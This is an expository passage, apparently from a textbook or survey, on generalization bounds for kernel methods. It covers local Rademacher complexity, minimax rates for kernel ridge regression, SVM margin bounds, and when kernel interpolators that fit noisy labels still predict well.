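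The ball contains infinitely many competitors, so we need the largest fluctuation among all those with excess risk up to r. Local Rademacher complexity measures it. The definition is the same as before, except that the supremum runs only over functions in the ball with E[f(x)²] ≤ r. (The proof applies it to differences f − f\*, which have norm at most 2B, and this only changes the constants.)

We can compute the local complexity from the kernel eigenvalues. Write f = Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ in the basis from Mercer's theorem. The two restrictions on f are Σ cⱼ² ≤ r and Σ cⱼ²/μⱼ ≤ B². Dividing the first by r and the second by B², then adding, gives

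Σⱼ cⱼ² / min(r, B²μⱼ) ≤ 2.

The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for the full ball then bounds the local complexity by

√( (2/n) Σᵢ min(r, B²μᵢ) ).

For large r, every term in the sum is B²μᵢ, so the bound again depends on the trace. For small r, each of the leading directions contributes only r, however large its eigenvalue. Bartlett and colleagues state the formula for B = 1 and a lower bound of the same form, so under mild conditions the formula is exact up to a constant factor.

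The excess risk of the least-squares fit over the ball is then at most of the order of the r that solves

r = √( (2/n) Σᵢ min(r, B²μᵢ) ).

A function whose excess risk is above this value is unlikely to have the lowest training error, because fluctuations are too small to make up for its higher test error. The theorem multiplies this value by 705. Bartlett and colleagues see no reason to think that this constant is optimal, but its size makes the result poor for certifying the error of a particular model, though still good for finding convergence rates.

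### The rate for polynomially decaying eigenvalues

Suppose μᵢ = i^(−a) for some a > 1. The terms B²μᵢ fall below r at about i₀ = (B²/r)^(1/a). The first i₀ terms of the sum contribute r·i₀, and the remaining terms contribute about r·i₀/(a − 1), so the whole sum is proportional to

r·i₀ = B^(2/a) · r^(1 − 1/a).

Squaring the equation for r and substituting gives r² ∝ B^(2/a) · r^(1 − 1/a) / n, and therefore

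r ∝ B^(2/(a+1)) · n^(−a/(a+1)).

As a approaches 1, the exponent approaches ½ and the improvement over the basic bound disappears. As a grows, the rate approaches 1/n, the rate for a fixed number of coefficients.

For a = 2 the rate is n^(−2/3). The one-dimensional Laplace kernel has this decay when the inputs are uniform on an interval. With B = 1 and constants left out:

| n | Basic rate, n^(−1/2) | Local rate, n^(−2/3) | Leading directions, n^(1/3) |
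|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0022 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Halving the excess risk takes about 2.8 times as much data at the local rate and four times as much at the basic rate. With 10,000 examples, the method in effect estimates 22 coefficients (last column), and each adds about 1/n to the excess risk, for a total of 22/10,000, or 0.0022.

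In practice we don't know the kernel eigenvalues. Bartlett and colleagues therefore give a version that uses the eigenvalues μ̂ᵢ of K/n. For the unit ball and k(x, x) ≤ 1, the excess risk is at most a constant times

min over h of ( h/n + √( (1/n) Σ_{i>h} μ̂ᵢ ) ),

plus a confidence term of order 1/n. Setting h = 0 gives the 1/√n rate. If n = 10,000 and μ̂ᵢ = 0.6/i², the expression is 0.0099 at h = 0 and falls to 0.0034 at h = 11. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, it is of order (ln n)/n.

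The eigenvalue decay also depends on how complicated the data are. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) applies the same local bound to data with intrinsic dimension d, which is measured through the kernel and can differ from the number of input coordinates. The eigenvalues then decay at least about as fast as i^(−(1 + 2/d)), so the bound shrinks about as fast as 1/n^((d + 2)/(2d + 2)). The exponent of n is 0.67 for d = 2 but only 0.55 for d = 10, so most of the advantage over 1/√n can disappear when d is large.

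### No method has a better exponent

Caponnetto and De Vito proved a matching lower bound in *Optimal Rates for the Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2007). It applies to the class of distributions whose eigenvalues decay like i^(−a) and whose true function has a norm below some fixed limit. For any learning algorithm and any large sample size n, at least one distribution in this class makes the excess risk at least of order n^(−a/(a+1)) with high probability. They also showed that kernel ridge regression with λ = ((ln n)/n)^(a/(a+1)) attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

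Their proof doesn't use uniform convergence. It works directly with the formula for the ridge solution and arrives at an excess risk of order

λ‖f\*‖² + σ²N(λ)/n, where N(λ) = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ),

plus smaller terms. The first term is the error from shrinking the fit towards zero and the second is the error from noise. N(λ) is the effective dimension. A direction with an eigenvalue far above λ adds nearly 1 to it, and a direction with an eigenvalue far below λ adds almost nothing. For μᵢ = i^(−2), n = 10,000 and λ = n^(−2/3), N(λ) is about 33, although the kernel has infinitely many features. (Sutherland (2017), in *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)*, corrected a constant in the bound on N(λ), but its dependence on λ was right and the main theorem stands.)

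The effective dimension is the local Rademacher complexity in another form. Each term λμᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) lies between ½·min(λ, μᵢ) and min(λ, μᵢ), so λN(λ) is within a factor of 2 of the sum in the local bound with B = 1 and r = λ. The two approaches therefore give the same exponent. The lower bound rules out a better one, so local uniform convergence is essentially optimal here.

The rate does depend on the true function being in the RKHS. *Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2023) gives the exponent as β/max{α, β + 1/a}. Here β measures the smoothness of the target, and α describes how well the kernel controls the largest values of functions. For a bounded kernel, α is at most 1. A target in the RKHS has β = 1, which gives a/(a + 1) again. A rougher target with β = ½ lies outside the RKHS, and when a = 2 it lowers the exponent from 2/3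 to 1/2.

These bounds remain useful when the labels are noisy. Caponnetto and De Vito's theorem allows Gaussian noise, and ridge regression handles the noise by not fitting it, so its training error stays close to the noise variance σ² instead of falling to zero.

### Margin bounds for support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the smallest-norm kernel classifier f that gives every training example a margin y·f(x) of at least 1. If no such f exists or its norm would be very large, the soft-margin version allows some margins below 1 and penalizes the shortfall.

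Let L̂₁(f) be the fraction of training examples with a margin below 1, and assume k(x, x) ≤ 1. The ramp-loss bound from the previous section implies that the error rate of f is at most L̂₁(f) plus a term of order ‖f‖/√n. For an SVM that achieves all its margins this is too pessimistic. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

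L(f) ≤ L̂₁(f) + c·(A + √(A·L̂₁(f))), where A = (‖f‖² ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n

and c is a constant. When all margins are at least 1, only the term cA remains, and it shrinks like (ln n)/n for a fixed norm. The reason is again the variance. An event with a small probability has a small variance, so if a classifier has no margin errors on a large sample, its true error rate must be very low.

The proof again uses the union bound over a finite class. Grønlund and colleagues randomly project the feature vectors onto about ‖f‖² ln n dimensions and round the projected function to a grid. Most margins change by less than ½, so an example with a margin of at least 1 usually stays on the correct side. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the number of dimensions, and dividing it by n gives the main part of A. The result also holds for kernels with infinitely many features.

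They also proved that the logarithm is necessary. For suitable norms and sample sizes, there is a distribution for which, with constant probability, some classifier achieves all its training margins but still has an error rate of order ‖f‖²(ln n)/n. When some margins fall short, their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of up to √(ln n / ln(1/L̂₁)). Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed this gap by replacing ln n with ln(e/L̂₁) under the square root. The earlier proof added the effects of rounding on the training data and on new data. Larsen and Schalburg observed that these effects are similar, so most of them cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

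The table shows how much each bound adds to L̂₁ for a classifier of norm 10 trained on a million examples. It sets all constants to 1 and leaves out the confidence terms, so it is only a rough comparison.

| Bound | All margins at least 1 | 5% of margins below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | 0.0014 | 0.0097 |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | 0.0010 | 0.0055 |

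Larsen and Schalburg's bound now matches the lower bound, up to a constant, for every combination of norm, margin errors and sample size that it covers, though they concede that one might call the improvement small.

"Tight" here means tight for the worst distribution. A bound that uses only the norm, the margins and n can't be better in general, but the true error on a particular dataset may be far lower, and a bound that also uses the kernel eigenvalues might show this. The lower bound for the worst classifier also doesn't rule out an algorithm that avoids bad classifiers. Grønlund and colleagues therefore proved another result, which shows that a better algorithm would gain little in the worst case. For every algorithm, there is a distribution on which some classifier f has margin errors on at most a fraction τ of the training data, yet the algorithm's error rate is at least τ plus a term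 of order ‖f‖²/n + ‖f‖√(τ/n), with probability at least 1/100.

### Exact fits without noise

Norm-based bounds can also explain why an interpolator predicts well if the labels contain no noise. Suppose yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) for every training example and f\* has finite norm. Then f\* is an interpolator, so the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is at most ‖f\*‖ for every sample size. The training error is zero, so when k(x, x) = 1 and ρ = 1 the bound on test error is about 2‖f\*‖/√n plus the confidence term. Both terms go to zero as n grows, even without a ridge penalty.

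The finite-norm assumption can fail even when the labels are noiseless. Suppose the label is 1 on one interval and −1 on another, with a gap between them. The Laplace kernel's RKHS contains a function that takes these values, but the Gaussian kernel's doesn't, because its functions are analytic, and an analytic function that equals 1 on an interval equals 1 everywhere. The norm of the Gaussian kernel's interpolant therefore grows without limit as the inputs fill the two intervals.

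Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, reached a similar conclusion without uniform convergence. Let fᵢ be the minimum-norm interpolant of the first i examples, with f₀ = 0. They showed that

(yᵢ − fᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² = sᵢ² · (‖fᵢ‖² − ‖fᵢ₋₁‖²),

where sᵢ is the distance in the RKHS from k(·, xᵢ) to the span of the earlier k(·, xⱼ). A surprising label increases the norm, and a label that the earlier fit predicted correctly leaves it unchanged. In the two-point example from the first section, with similarity 0.5 and labels 1 and −1, the first interpolant predicts 0.5 at the second input. The squared error is 2.25. The squared norm rises from 1 to 4 and s₂² is 0.75, so the right-hand side is also 2.25.

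If k(x, x) ≤ 1, then sᵢ ≤ 1, and adding up the identities shows that the total squared error of these one-step-ahead predictions is at most ‖fₙ‖². For labels ±1, each wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1. If the final interpolant has norm 10, at most 100 of the predictions therefore have the wrong sign, regardless of the examples' order or source. If the examples are independent and the error rate doesn't increase with more data, the error rate after n examples is at most the expected value of ‖fₙ‖²/n. For a norm of 10 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.01, compared with 0.2 from the basic bound. However, Liang and Recht warn that the norm may grow rapidly in regression problems.

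### A measure that depends on the labels

Since the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is yᵀK⁻¹y, we can compute the main term of the bound from the training data alone. Up to a constant, it is

√(yᵀK⁻¹y / n).

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this quantity to study neural networks. They considered networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Gradient descent trained only the hidden layer, starting from small random weights. If the layer is wide enough, the network's predictions during training stay close to those of a kernel method with the kernel matrix

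Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π,

for inputs of length 1. The total distance that the weights move is about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), so it plays the part of the RKHS norm. The resulting bound on test error is

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n)

plus a small term, for a 1-Lipschitz loss with values in [0, 1]. The factor of 2 comes from the diagonal of H, whose entries are all ½. Putting Tr H = n/2 into the basic bound gives the same expression. The width of the network doesn't appear in it, although the theorem requires a width that grows as a high power of n.

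Like kernel interpolators, large networks can fit random labels exactly, as Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017. Unlike the training error, the measure can tell random labels from true ones. If vⱼ are the eigenvectors of H and ηⱼ its eigenvalues, then

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀy)²/ηⱼ,

which is small when the labels line up with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of small photographs. The true labels lined up well with the leading eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. When they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, the measure rose and closely followed the trend in test error. Gradient descent also took longer to fit the random labels.

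The bound is necessarily useless when the labels ±1 are completely random. The average of yᵀH⁻¹y over the labels is Tr(H⁻¹). The eigenvalues of H average ½, so their reciprocals average at least 2, and the trace is at least 2n. The bound is therefore roughly 2 or more, while the loss never exceeds 1. No useful bound is possible for these labels, because nobody can predict them.

At the other extreme, the measure stays bounded for any n with some noiseless targets. If y = α(β·x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ. For a linear function with α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, this limit is 3, and the main term of the bound is 0.042 with 10,000 examples. The theorem does not cover p = 3 and higher odd powers because they are missing from the kernel's power series.

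### The norm must grow more slowly than √n

The bounds for ridge regression, SVMs and noiseless interpolation all need the norm to grow more slowly than √n, with the margin fixed at 1 for classification. If the norm grows like n^q, the term 2‖f‖/√n scales as n^(q − ½). For q = 0.4 it still goes to zero, but ten times as much data reduces it by only 21%. Bounds with faster rates don't relax the condition, because Liang and Recht's bound and the margin bounds also need ‖f‖²/n to be small. For classification, the lower bound for arbitrary algorithms shows that once ‖f‖² is comparable to n, the existence of a classifier with good margins no longer guarantees that any algorithm can find a good predictor.

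With noisy labels, ridge regression satisfies the condition because of its penalty. Noise adds at most about σ²N(λ)/(nλ) to the expected squared norm. For μᵢ = i^(−2) and λ = n^(−2/3), this is about 1.6σ² at any large sample size. A soft-margin SVM can leave mislabelled examples on the wrong side of the boundary, which raises L̂₁. An interpolator must fit them all, and Belkin and colleagues proved that the norm of a Gaussian-kernel classifier that overfits noisy labels grows nearly exponentially with n.

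## What happens to the bounds when a kernel machine fits noisy labels exactly?

The standard bounds become too large to be useful, but the kernel machine often predicts nearly as well as the noise allows. Belkin and colleagues documented this in 2018 with experiments on eight datasets and a theorem about how large the norm must become. Their paper started a dispute over whether uniform convergence can explain how interpolators behave at all.

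### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had earlier reported a similar finding about neural networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, though its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 86%. Other networks fitted the random labels almost as well, and some fitted images made of random pixels.

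Rademacher complexity is almost exactly a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. These networks fit random labels, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that their complexity is close to the maximum of 1. The resulting bound allows any error rate, so it can't explain the networks' 86% test accuracy.

Norm-based bounds for kernel methods may still be informative, because fitting random labels often requires a much larger norm than fitting true ones. Belkin accepts in his 2021 survey that the random-label experiment doesn't rule out these bounds when the Bayes risk is small. A harder test is a dataset with so much label noise that every interpolator needs a large norm.

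Zhang and colleagues also fitted kernel machines to MNIST's handwritten digits by solving Kα = y. The test error was 1.2%, and a ridge penalty didn't improve it. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images before fitting, the test error halved to 0.6%, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The two norms belong to different function spaces, so this comparison is only weak evidence against using the norm to predict test error.

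### Exact fits on real data

Belkin and colleagues used six real datasets: three of images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains house numbers), two of speech (TIMIT and HINT-S) and one of online posts (20 Newsgroups). They fitted each with a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel, using two methods. They solved Kα = y directly, which gives the minimum-norm interpolant. They also ran an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the function from a small batch of examples at a time, for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data).

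The table compares the test error of the exact fit with the lowest test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 epochs, in per cent.

| Dataset | Gaussian, best epoch | Gaussian, exact fit | Laplace, best epoch | Laplace, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.74 | 51.56 | 48.79 | 48.75 |
| SVHN | 23.82 | 24.30 | 23.47 | 23.54 |
| TIMIT | 36.56 | 36.61 | 36.50 | 36.51 |
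| HINT-S | 13.10 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36.15 | 38.75 | 34.20 | 33.95 |

Choosing the best epoch by its test error makes early stopping look better than it is. Even so, the exact fit with the Laplace kernel is never more than 0.1 percentage points worse than early stopping. With the Gaussian kernel, the exact fit is less than one point worse on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups, where it is 2.6 points worse.

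These results alone do not show that norm-based bounds fail, because nobody knows the Bayes risk of a real dataset. If the labels have almost no noise, the bounds for noiseless interpolation might apply.

### Exact fits with known noise

Belkin and colleagues therefore created two synthetic datasets with a known Bayes risk. Each input has 50 coordinates, and only the first depends on the class. In one dataset, that coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for one class and 10 for the other. A classifier that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 5 is almost never wrong.

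Adding 1% label noise to this dataset raised the norm of the Gaussian-kernel fit more than tenfold, but the test error stayed near 1%, which Belkin and colleagues describe as optimal. By their formula, replacing 1% of the labels with coin flips gives a Bayes risk of 0.5%, so the fit may have been half a percentage point above the optimum. With 10% noise, the classifiers did slightly worse than the best possible. The norms also grew quickly with the number of examples. The reported norms are lower limits, because the kernel matrices were too badly conditioned for an accurate solution.

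In the other synthetic dataset, the two means are only two standard deviations apart, and the best possible classifier errs on 15.9% of examples. Adding label noise hardly changed the interpolant's norm, presumably because it already had to fit so many noisy labels. Its error stayed within 5% of the optimum.

The MNIST results make it possible to work out how much harm the fitted noise does. If random labels replace a fraction ε of the labels in a problem with k classes, a classifier with error rate e on the original labels has error rate

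ε(k − 1)/k + (1 − ε)e

on the noisy ones. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, even a perfect classifier has an error rate of 9%. Solving for e gives the last column of this table, for 15,000 training examples:

| Method | Error without added noise | Error with 10% noise | Implied error on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interpolant | 2.07% | 12.16% | 3.5% |
| Laplace interpolant | 2.39% | 11.41% | 2.7% |
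| Nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% | 13.6% |

All three methods fit every training label, including the random ones. The noise almost triples the nearest-neighbour rule's error on the original labels, but raises the Laplace interpolant's by only 0.3 points.

Belkin and colleagues corrupted up to 80% of the labels in MNIST and the second synthetic dataset, and accuracy was still well above chance. At 80% corruption, the best possible error rate on the synthetic data is 43.2% and guessing gives 50%, so a bound that explained this performance would have to fall between the two.

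### Fitting noise is much harder for the Gaussian kernel

Belkin and colleagues also counted how many epochs gradient descent needed to classify every training example correctly, with the true labels and with completely random ones.

| Dataset | Laplace, true | Laplace, random | Gaussian, true | Gaussian, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

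According to the paper's text, fitting random labels with the Laplace kernel takes at most twice as many epochs as fitting the original labels. But on SVHN, the number of epochs rose from 8 to 21, a factor of 2.6. With the Gaussian kernel, it rose by a factor of 23 on SVHN and 44 on MNIST.

Gradient descent takes more steps to fit noisy labels with the Gaussian kernel than with the Laplace kernel because fitting opposite labels on nearby inputs requires a much larger norm with the Gaussian kernel. Belkin (2018) points out in *Approximation beats concentration?* that each step can increase the norm by at most a constant, so reaching a function of very large norm takes many steps. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors, with and without added noise, so we can infer little about how well the fitted function predicts from how hard it is to fit the noise.

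### Noise forces the norm to grow

Belkin and colleagues' theorem concerns the Gaussian kernel and similarly smooth ones. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, the labels are ±1, and the Bayes risk L\* is above zero. Then, with high probability, every function with a margin y·f(x) of at least t at all training points has a norm greater than

A·exp(C·n^(1/d)),

where A and C are positive constants that don't depend on n. An interpolator has a margin of exactly 1 everywhere, so the theorem applies with t = 1. (The paper's definition requires the margin on only a fixed share of the training points, but the proof needs it on all of them.)

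The proof shows that a ball of small radius B can't contain such a function. It uses the hinge loss max(0, t − y·f(x)), which is zero when the margin is at least t.

Label noise keeps the expected hinge loss above zero for every function. At an input where the less likely label has probability p, a prediction v between −t and t has expected loss

(1 − p)(t − v) + p(t + v) = t − (1 − 2p)v ≥ 2tp,

if the more likely label is 1, and by symmetry the same holds if it is −1. Predictions outside this range do no better. Averaging over inputs gives an expected loss of at least 2tL\*.

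Next we need a measure of complexity for the ball. A class of functions γ-shatters a set of points if each point has a threshold such that, for any pattern of signs, some function in the class is more than γ above the threshold at every plus and more than γ below it at every minus. The fat-shattering dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It is a version of the VC dimension that takes the size of the function values into account. By a classical uniform convergence result, with high probability every f in the ball satisfies

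|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ c₁γ + c₂√(V/n),

where L and L̂ are now the expected and average hinge loss. (To keep the loss bounded, we can clip all predictions to lie between −t and t, which doesn't affect the rest of the argument.)

For smooth kernels, V is at most of order (ln(B/γ))^d. A theorem from approximation theory implies that the values of f at m points on a grid determine f everywhere in the region, up to an error of at most c₃B·exp(−c₄m^(1/d)). The functions reconstructed from these values all belong to a single m-dimensional linear space. An m of order (ln(B/γ))^d is enough to bring the error below γ. Suppose the ball γ-shatters N points. Replacing each function by its reconstruction changes its values by less than γ, so the reconstructions still fall on the correct sides of the thresholds. A linear space of dimension m can achieve every pattern of signs on at most m + 1 points, so N ≤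 m + 1, which gives the bound on V.

Finally, suppose the ball contains a function with a margin of at least t at every training point. Its training loss is zero and its expected loss is at least 2tL\*, so

2tL\* ≤ c₁γ + c₂√(V/n).

Setting γ = tL\*/c₁ gives V ≥ (tL\*/c₂)²·n. Since V is at most of order (ln(B/γ))^d, ln(B/γ) must be at least of order n^(1/d). Taking exponentials proves the theorem.

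This proof itself uses uniform convergence. It uses a valid bound on the gap for every function in a small ball to show that no function in the ball can fit the noise. The theorem therefore can't show that uniform convergence is wrong for kernel methods, only that certain bounds give no useful guarantee for an interpolator.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The exponent n^(1/d) grows very slowly when d is large. The synthetic datasets have d = 50, and for n = 10,000 the exponent is

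10,000^(1/50) ≈ 1.2.

Doubling the number of examples raises n^(1/d) to only 1.22. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 60,000 examples, it is 1.014. The constants A and C are unknown, so the theorem gives no numerical lower bound on the norm in any of the experiments. If both constants were 1, the exponential bound for d = 50 would not overtake √n until n reached about 10^104.

The theorem may be more relevant than these figures suggest, because real data often lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Belkin mentions this possibility but leaves the role of intrinsic dimension open. The norms in the experiments grew with n, as the theorem predicts, but that is also consistent with growth at the rate √n, which causes a different problem for the bounds.

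### When the norm grows too fast

Most bounds for kernel methods increase as a power of the norm and decrease as a power of n, so they diverge if the norm grows almost exponentially with n. With d = 4 and, for illustration, A = C = 1, the norm is at least 22,000 for 10,000 examples, and the complexity term 2B/√n is at least 440. For a million examples, the complexity term is at least 10^11.

Whether a bound diverges depends on its form. Belkin's bound for smooth kernels has a complexity term of order (ln(nB))^(d/2)/√n, which depends on the norm B only through its logarithm. If the norm grows no faster than the theorem requires, this term levels off at a constant. Belkin and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds exist, but argue that they don't help with interpolators because they contain a non-zero accuracy parameter (the γ in the proof) and their constants are too loose.

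### When the norm grows like √n

A norm that grows much more slowly can still prevent the bound from shrinking. Suppose the training inputs are so far apart, relative to the bandwidth, that the kernel matrix K is close to the identity. With labels ±1, the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant is

yᵀK⁻¹y ≈ yᵀy = n.

So B/√n = 1, and the complexity term stays at 2 however much data we collect. The norm is also the same for every labelling, so we can't use it to tell true labels from random ones.

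Label noise forces the norm to grow at least this fast, up to a constant, for any kernel with k(x, x) = 1. To see this, replace the fat-shattering bound in the proof with the basic Rademacher bound. Taking t = 1 and ignoring the confidence term, we get 2L\* ≤ 2B/√n, and therefore

B ≥ L\*·√n.

With a Bayes risk of 10% and 10,000 examples, an interpolator has a norm of at least 10, or about 9 if we include the confidence term. This argument has no unknown constants, doesn't depend on the dimension, and also covers the Laplace kernel. The complexity term of an interpolator is therefore at least 2L\*.

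Zhou and colleagues calculated the norm exactly in the junk-features model, a linear regression with a few informative features and very many weak, irrelevant ones. The minimum-norm interpolant in this model is consistent if the total variance of the irrelevant features grows more slowly than n. If that variance also grows without limit, the squared norm times E‖x‖²/n tends to the noise variance σ². The bound on Rademacher complexity therefore tends to σ instead of zero.

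The usual treatment of squared loss, with growing caps Qₙ on the predictions and Tₙ on the labels, makes the bound even looser. It bounds the test error by about 4σ(Qₙ + Tₙ), which would match the true limit of σ² only if Qₙ + Tₙ approached σ/4.

### The gap is at least the Bayes risk

An interpolator has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its test error, which is at least the Bayes risk. No correct bound on the gap can therefore be smaller than the Bayes risk, whatever the interpolator's norm and however large n is.

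For ridge regression, the training error stays near the noise level and the gap goes to zero. A bound on the gap that is ten times too large still goes to zero, so we only need more data to get the same guarantee. For an interpolator, the gap never falls below L\*, so a bound that is ten times too large stays at 10L\* or more however much data we have.

Belkin works out how accurate the bound would have to be. If coin flips replace a fraction q of the labels in a noiseless two-class problem, a correct bound must be at least the Bayes risk of q/2, and a useful one must be below ½, the error rate of guessing. The bound can therefore be at most 1/q times the Bayes risk. This factor is 10 for q = 0.1 but only 1.25 for q = 0.8, and a proof of consistency needs a factor that tends to 1. Standard bounds contain logarithms and numerical constants far larger than this, and symmetrisation alone can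 contribute a factor of 2.

A bound on the gap can't be smaller than the noise level, but it can still be informative. Sterkenburg and colleagues note this limit and conclude that such bounds "would be vacuous", which doesn't follow. If the Bayes risk is 5%, a bound of 6% is possible, and for an interpolator it would guarantee 94% accuracy. A bound that tended to exactly 5% would prove consistency. To show that uniform convergence fails, one has to show that no bound can be this accurate, and the size of the gap alone doesn't establish that.

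### Do accurate enough bounds exist?

In 2018, Belkin and colleagues knew of no complexity-based bound with sufficiently tight constants, and they doubted that one existed. In a 2019 talk that Zhou and colleagues quote, Belkin said there were no such bounds "and no reason they should exist."

In his 2021 survey, Belkin reasons that a useful bound would have to reflect the noise level q, and he finds it hard to see how a measure based on norms or covering numbers could do so. One could estimate the noise by cross-validation and include the estimate in the measure, but he questions whether the result would still be a useful generalisation bound. He also cites later proofs that certain kinds of uniform bound must fail in particular settings.

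He would prefer a theory that doesn't require training error to approximate test error, and offers the nearest-neighbour rule as a precedent. The rule's test error tends to at most twice the Bayes risk, a classical result whose proof never uses the training error.

The objection about the noise level is weaker for regression than for classification. When K is close to the identity and the labels are ±1, the norm contains no information about q. But in Zhou and colleagues' junk-features model, the squared norm is proportional to σ², so a quantity computed from the norm reflects the noise. Zhou and colleagues accept that a successful bound would need very tight constants, but they call finding these constants "perhaps a difficult task, but not impossible". They point out that the exact constant in the worst-case bound is already known for linear predictors with a Lipschitz loss.

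## When does a kernel machine that fits noise still predict well?

Whether a kernel machine that fits noise still predicts well depends mainly on how fast the kernel eigenvalues decay. When they decay slowly, the minimum-norm interpolant spreads the label noise over many weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions at new inputs. When they decay quickly, the test error can grow without limit. For common kernels in a fixed number of dimensions, theory and experiments indicate that the test error stays above the Bayes risk however much data we collect, so no correct bound can prove consistency in these cases.

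### A formula for the test error

In 2020 and 2021, several groups used methods from statistical physics and random matrix theory to derive an approximate formula for the test error of kernel regression. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues used this formula in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) to work out how the test error of interpolants changes as the sample size n grows.

The formula needs only the kernel eigenvalues μᵢ, the noise variance σ² and the coefficients vᵢ of the true function f\* = Σᵢ vᵢψᵢ. We first find the κ > 0 that solves

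Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) = n,

and write wᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ). The test error of the minimum-norm interpolant is then approximately

E · (Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²), where E = n / (n − Σᵢ wᵢ²).

Each wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the coefficient vᵢ that the interpolant recovers on average. Ridge regression with penalty κ and unlimited data would shrink the coefficients by the same factors, so the interpolant has an implicit ridge penalty even though λ = 0. The shares add up to n, so n examples recover the equivalent of n full coefficients.

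The sum in the brackets is the bias, the error from coefficients that the interpolant recovers only partly. The factor E multiplies both the bias and the noise. Since the shares add up to n, we can also write

1/E = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ).

A direction contributes to this sum only if the interpolant learns it partly. If the interpolant fully learns roughly n directions and ignores the rest, the sum is small and E is large. Fitting the data then means solving n noisy equations for roughly n unknowns, with no spare unknowns to absorb the noise. If most of the total comes from a huge number of directions that each contribute a tiny share, E is close to 1.

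### Power-law eigenvalues

Suppose μᵢ = i^(−a) for some a > 1, so that wᵢ = 1/(1 + κiᵃ). For large n we can treat i as a continuous variable and replace the sums with integrals. Differentiating gives

−i · dw/di = a · w(1 − w).

Now integrate both sides from zero to infinity. Integration by parts turns the left side into ∫ w di, which equals n. The right side is a·∫ w(1 − w) di, which equals a·n/E. Therefore

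E = a.

Mallinar and colleagues reached this result through two longer integrals whose complicated factors cancel, and suspected that a simpler derivation existed.

As n grows, κ goes to zero and every wᵢ tends to 1, so the bias disappears and the test error tends to aσ². For a = 2, fitting the noise exactly raises the test error from σ² to 2σ², even with unlimited data. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same limit in regression, because it copies one training label, including its noise.

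With a = 2, the interpolant recovers about 98% of coefficient number n/10, 29% of coefficient number n and 0.4% of coefficient number 10n. This gradual decline keeps E moderate. If the eigenvalues decay like e^(−i) instead, the share recovered falls from 99% to 1% within about nine coefficients. The sum of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) is then about 1 for any n, so E is about n.

The integration by parts works for any smooth sequence of eigenvalues if we replace a with the local slope −d(ln μᵢ)/d(ln i). E is then a weighted average of these slopes, with the most weight on directions whose share is near one half. The damage from fitting noise therefore depends on how steeply the eigenvalues fall around the point where there is too little data to learn further directions well.

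### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues used the formula to distinguish three outcomes for a method that fits noisy labels exactly. Overfitting is benign if the test error tends to the Bayes risk, tempered if it tends to a finite value above the Bayes risk, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. In classification the error can't exceed 1, so catastrophic overfitting means the classifier does no better than guessing.

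| Eigenvalues | E for large n | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·(ln i)²) | tends to 1 | benign |
| i^(−1.1) | 1.1 | tempered |
| i^(−2) | 2 | tempered |
| exp(−(ln i)²) | about 2 ln n | catastrophic |
| e^(−i) | about n | catastrophic |

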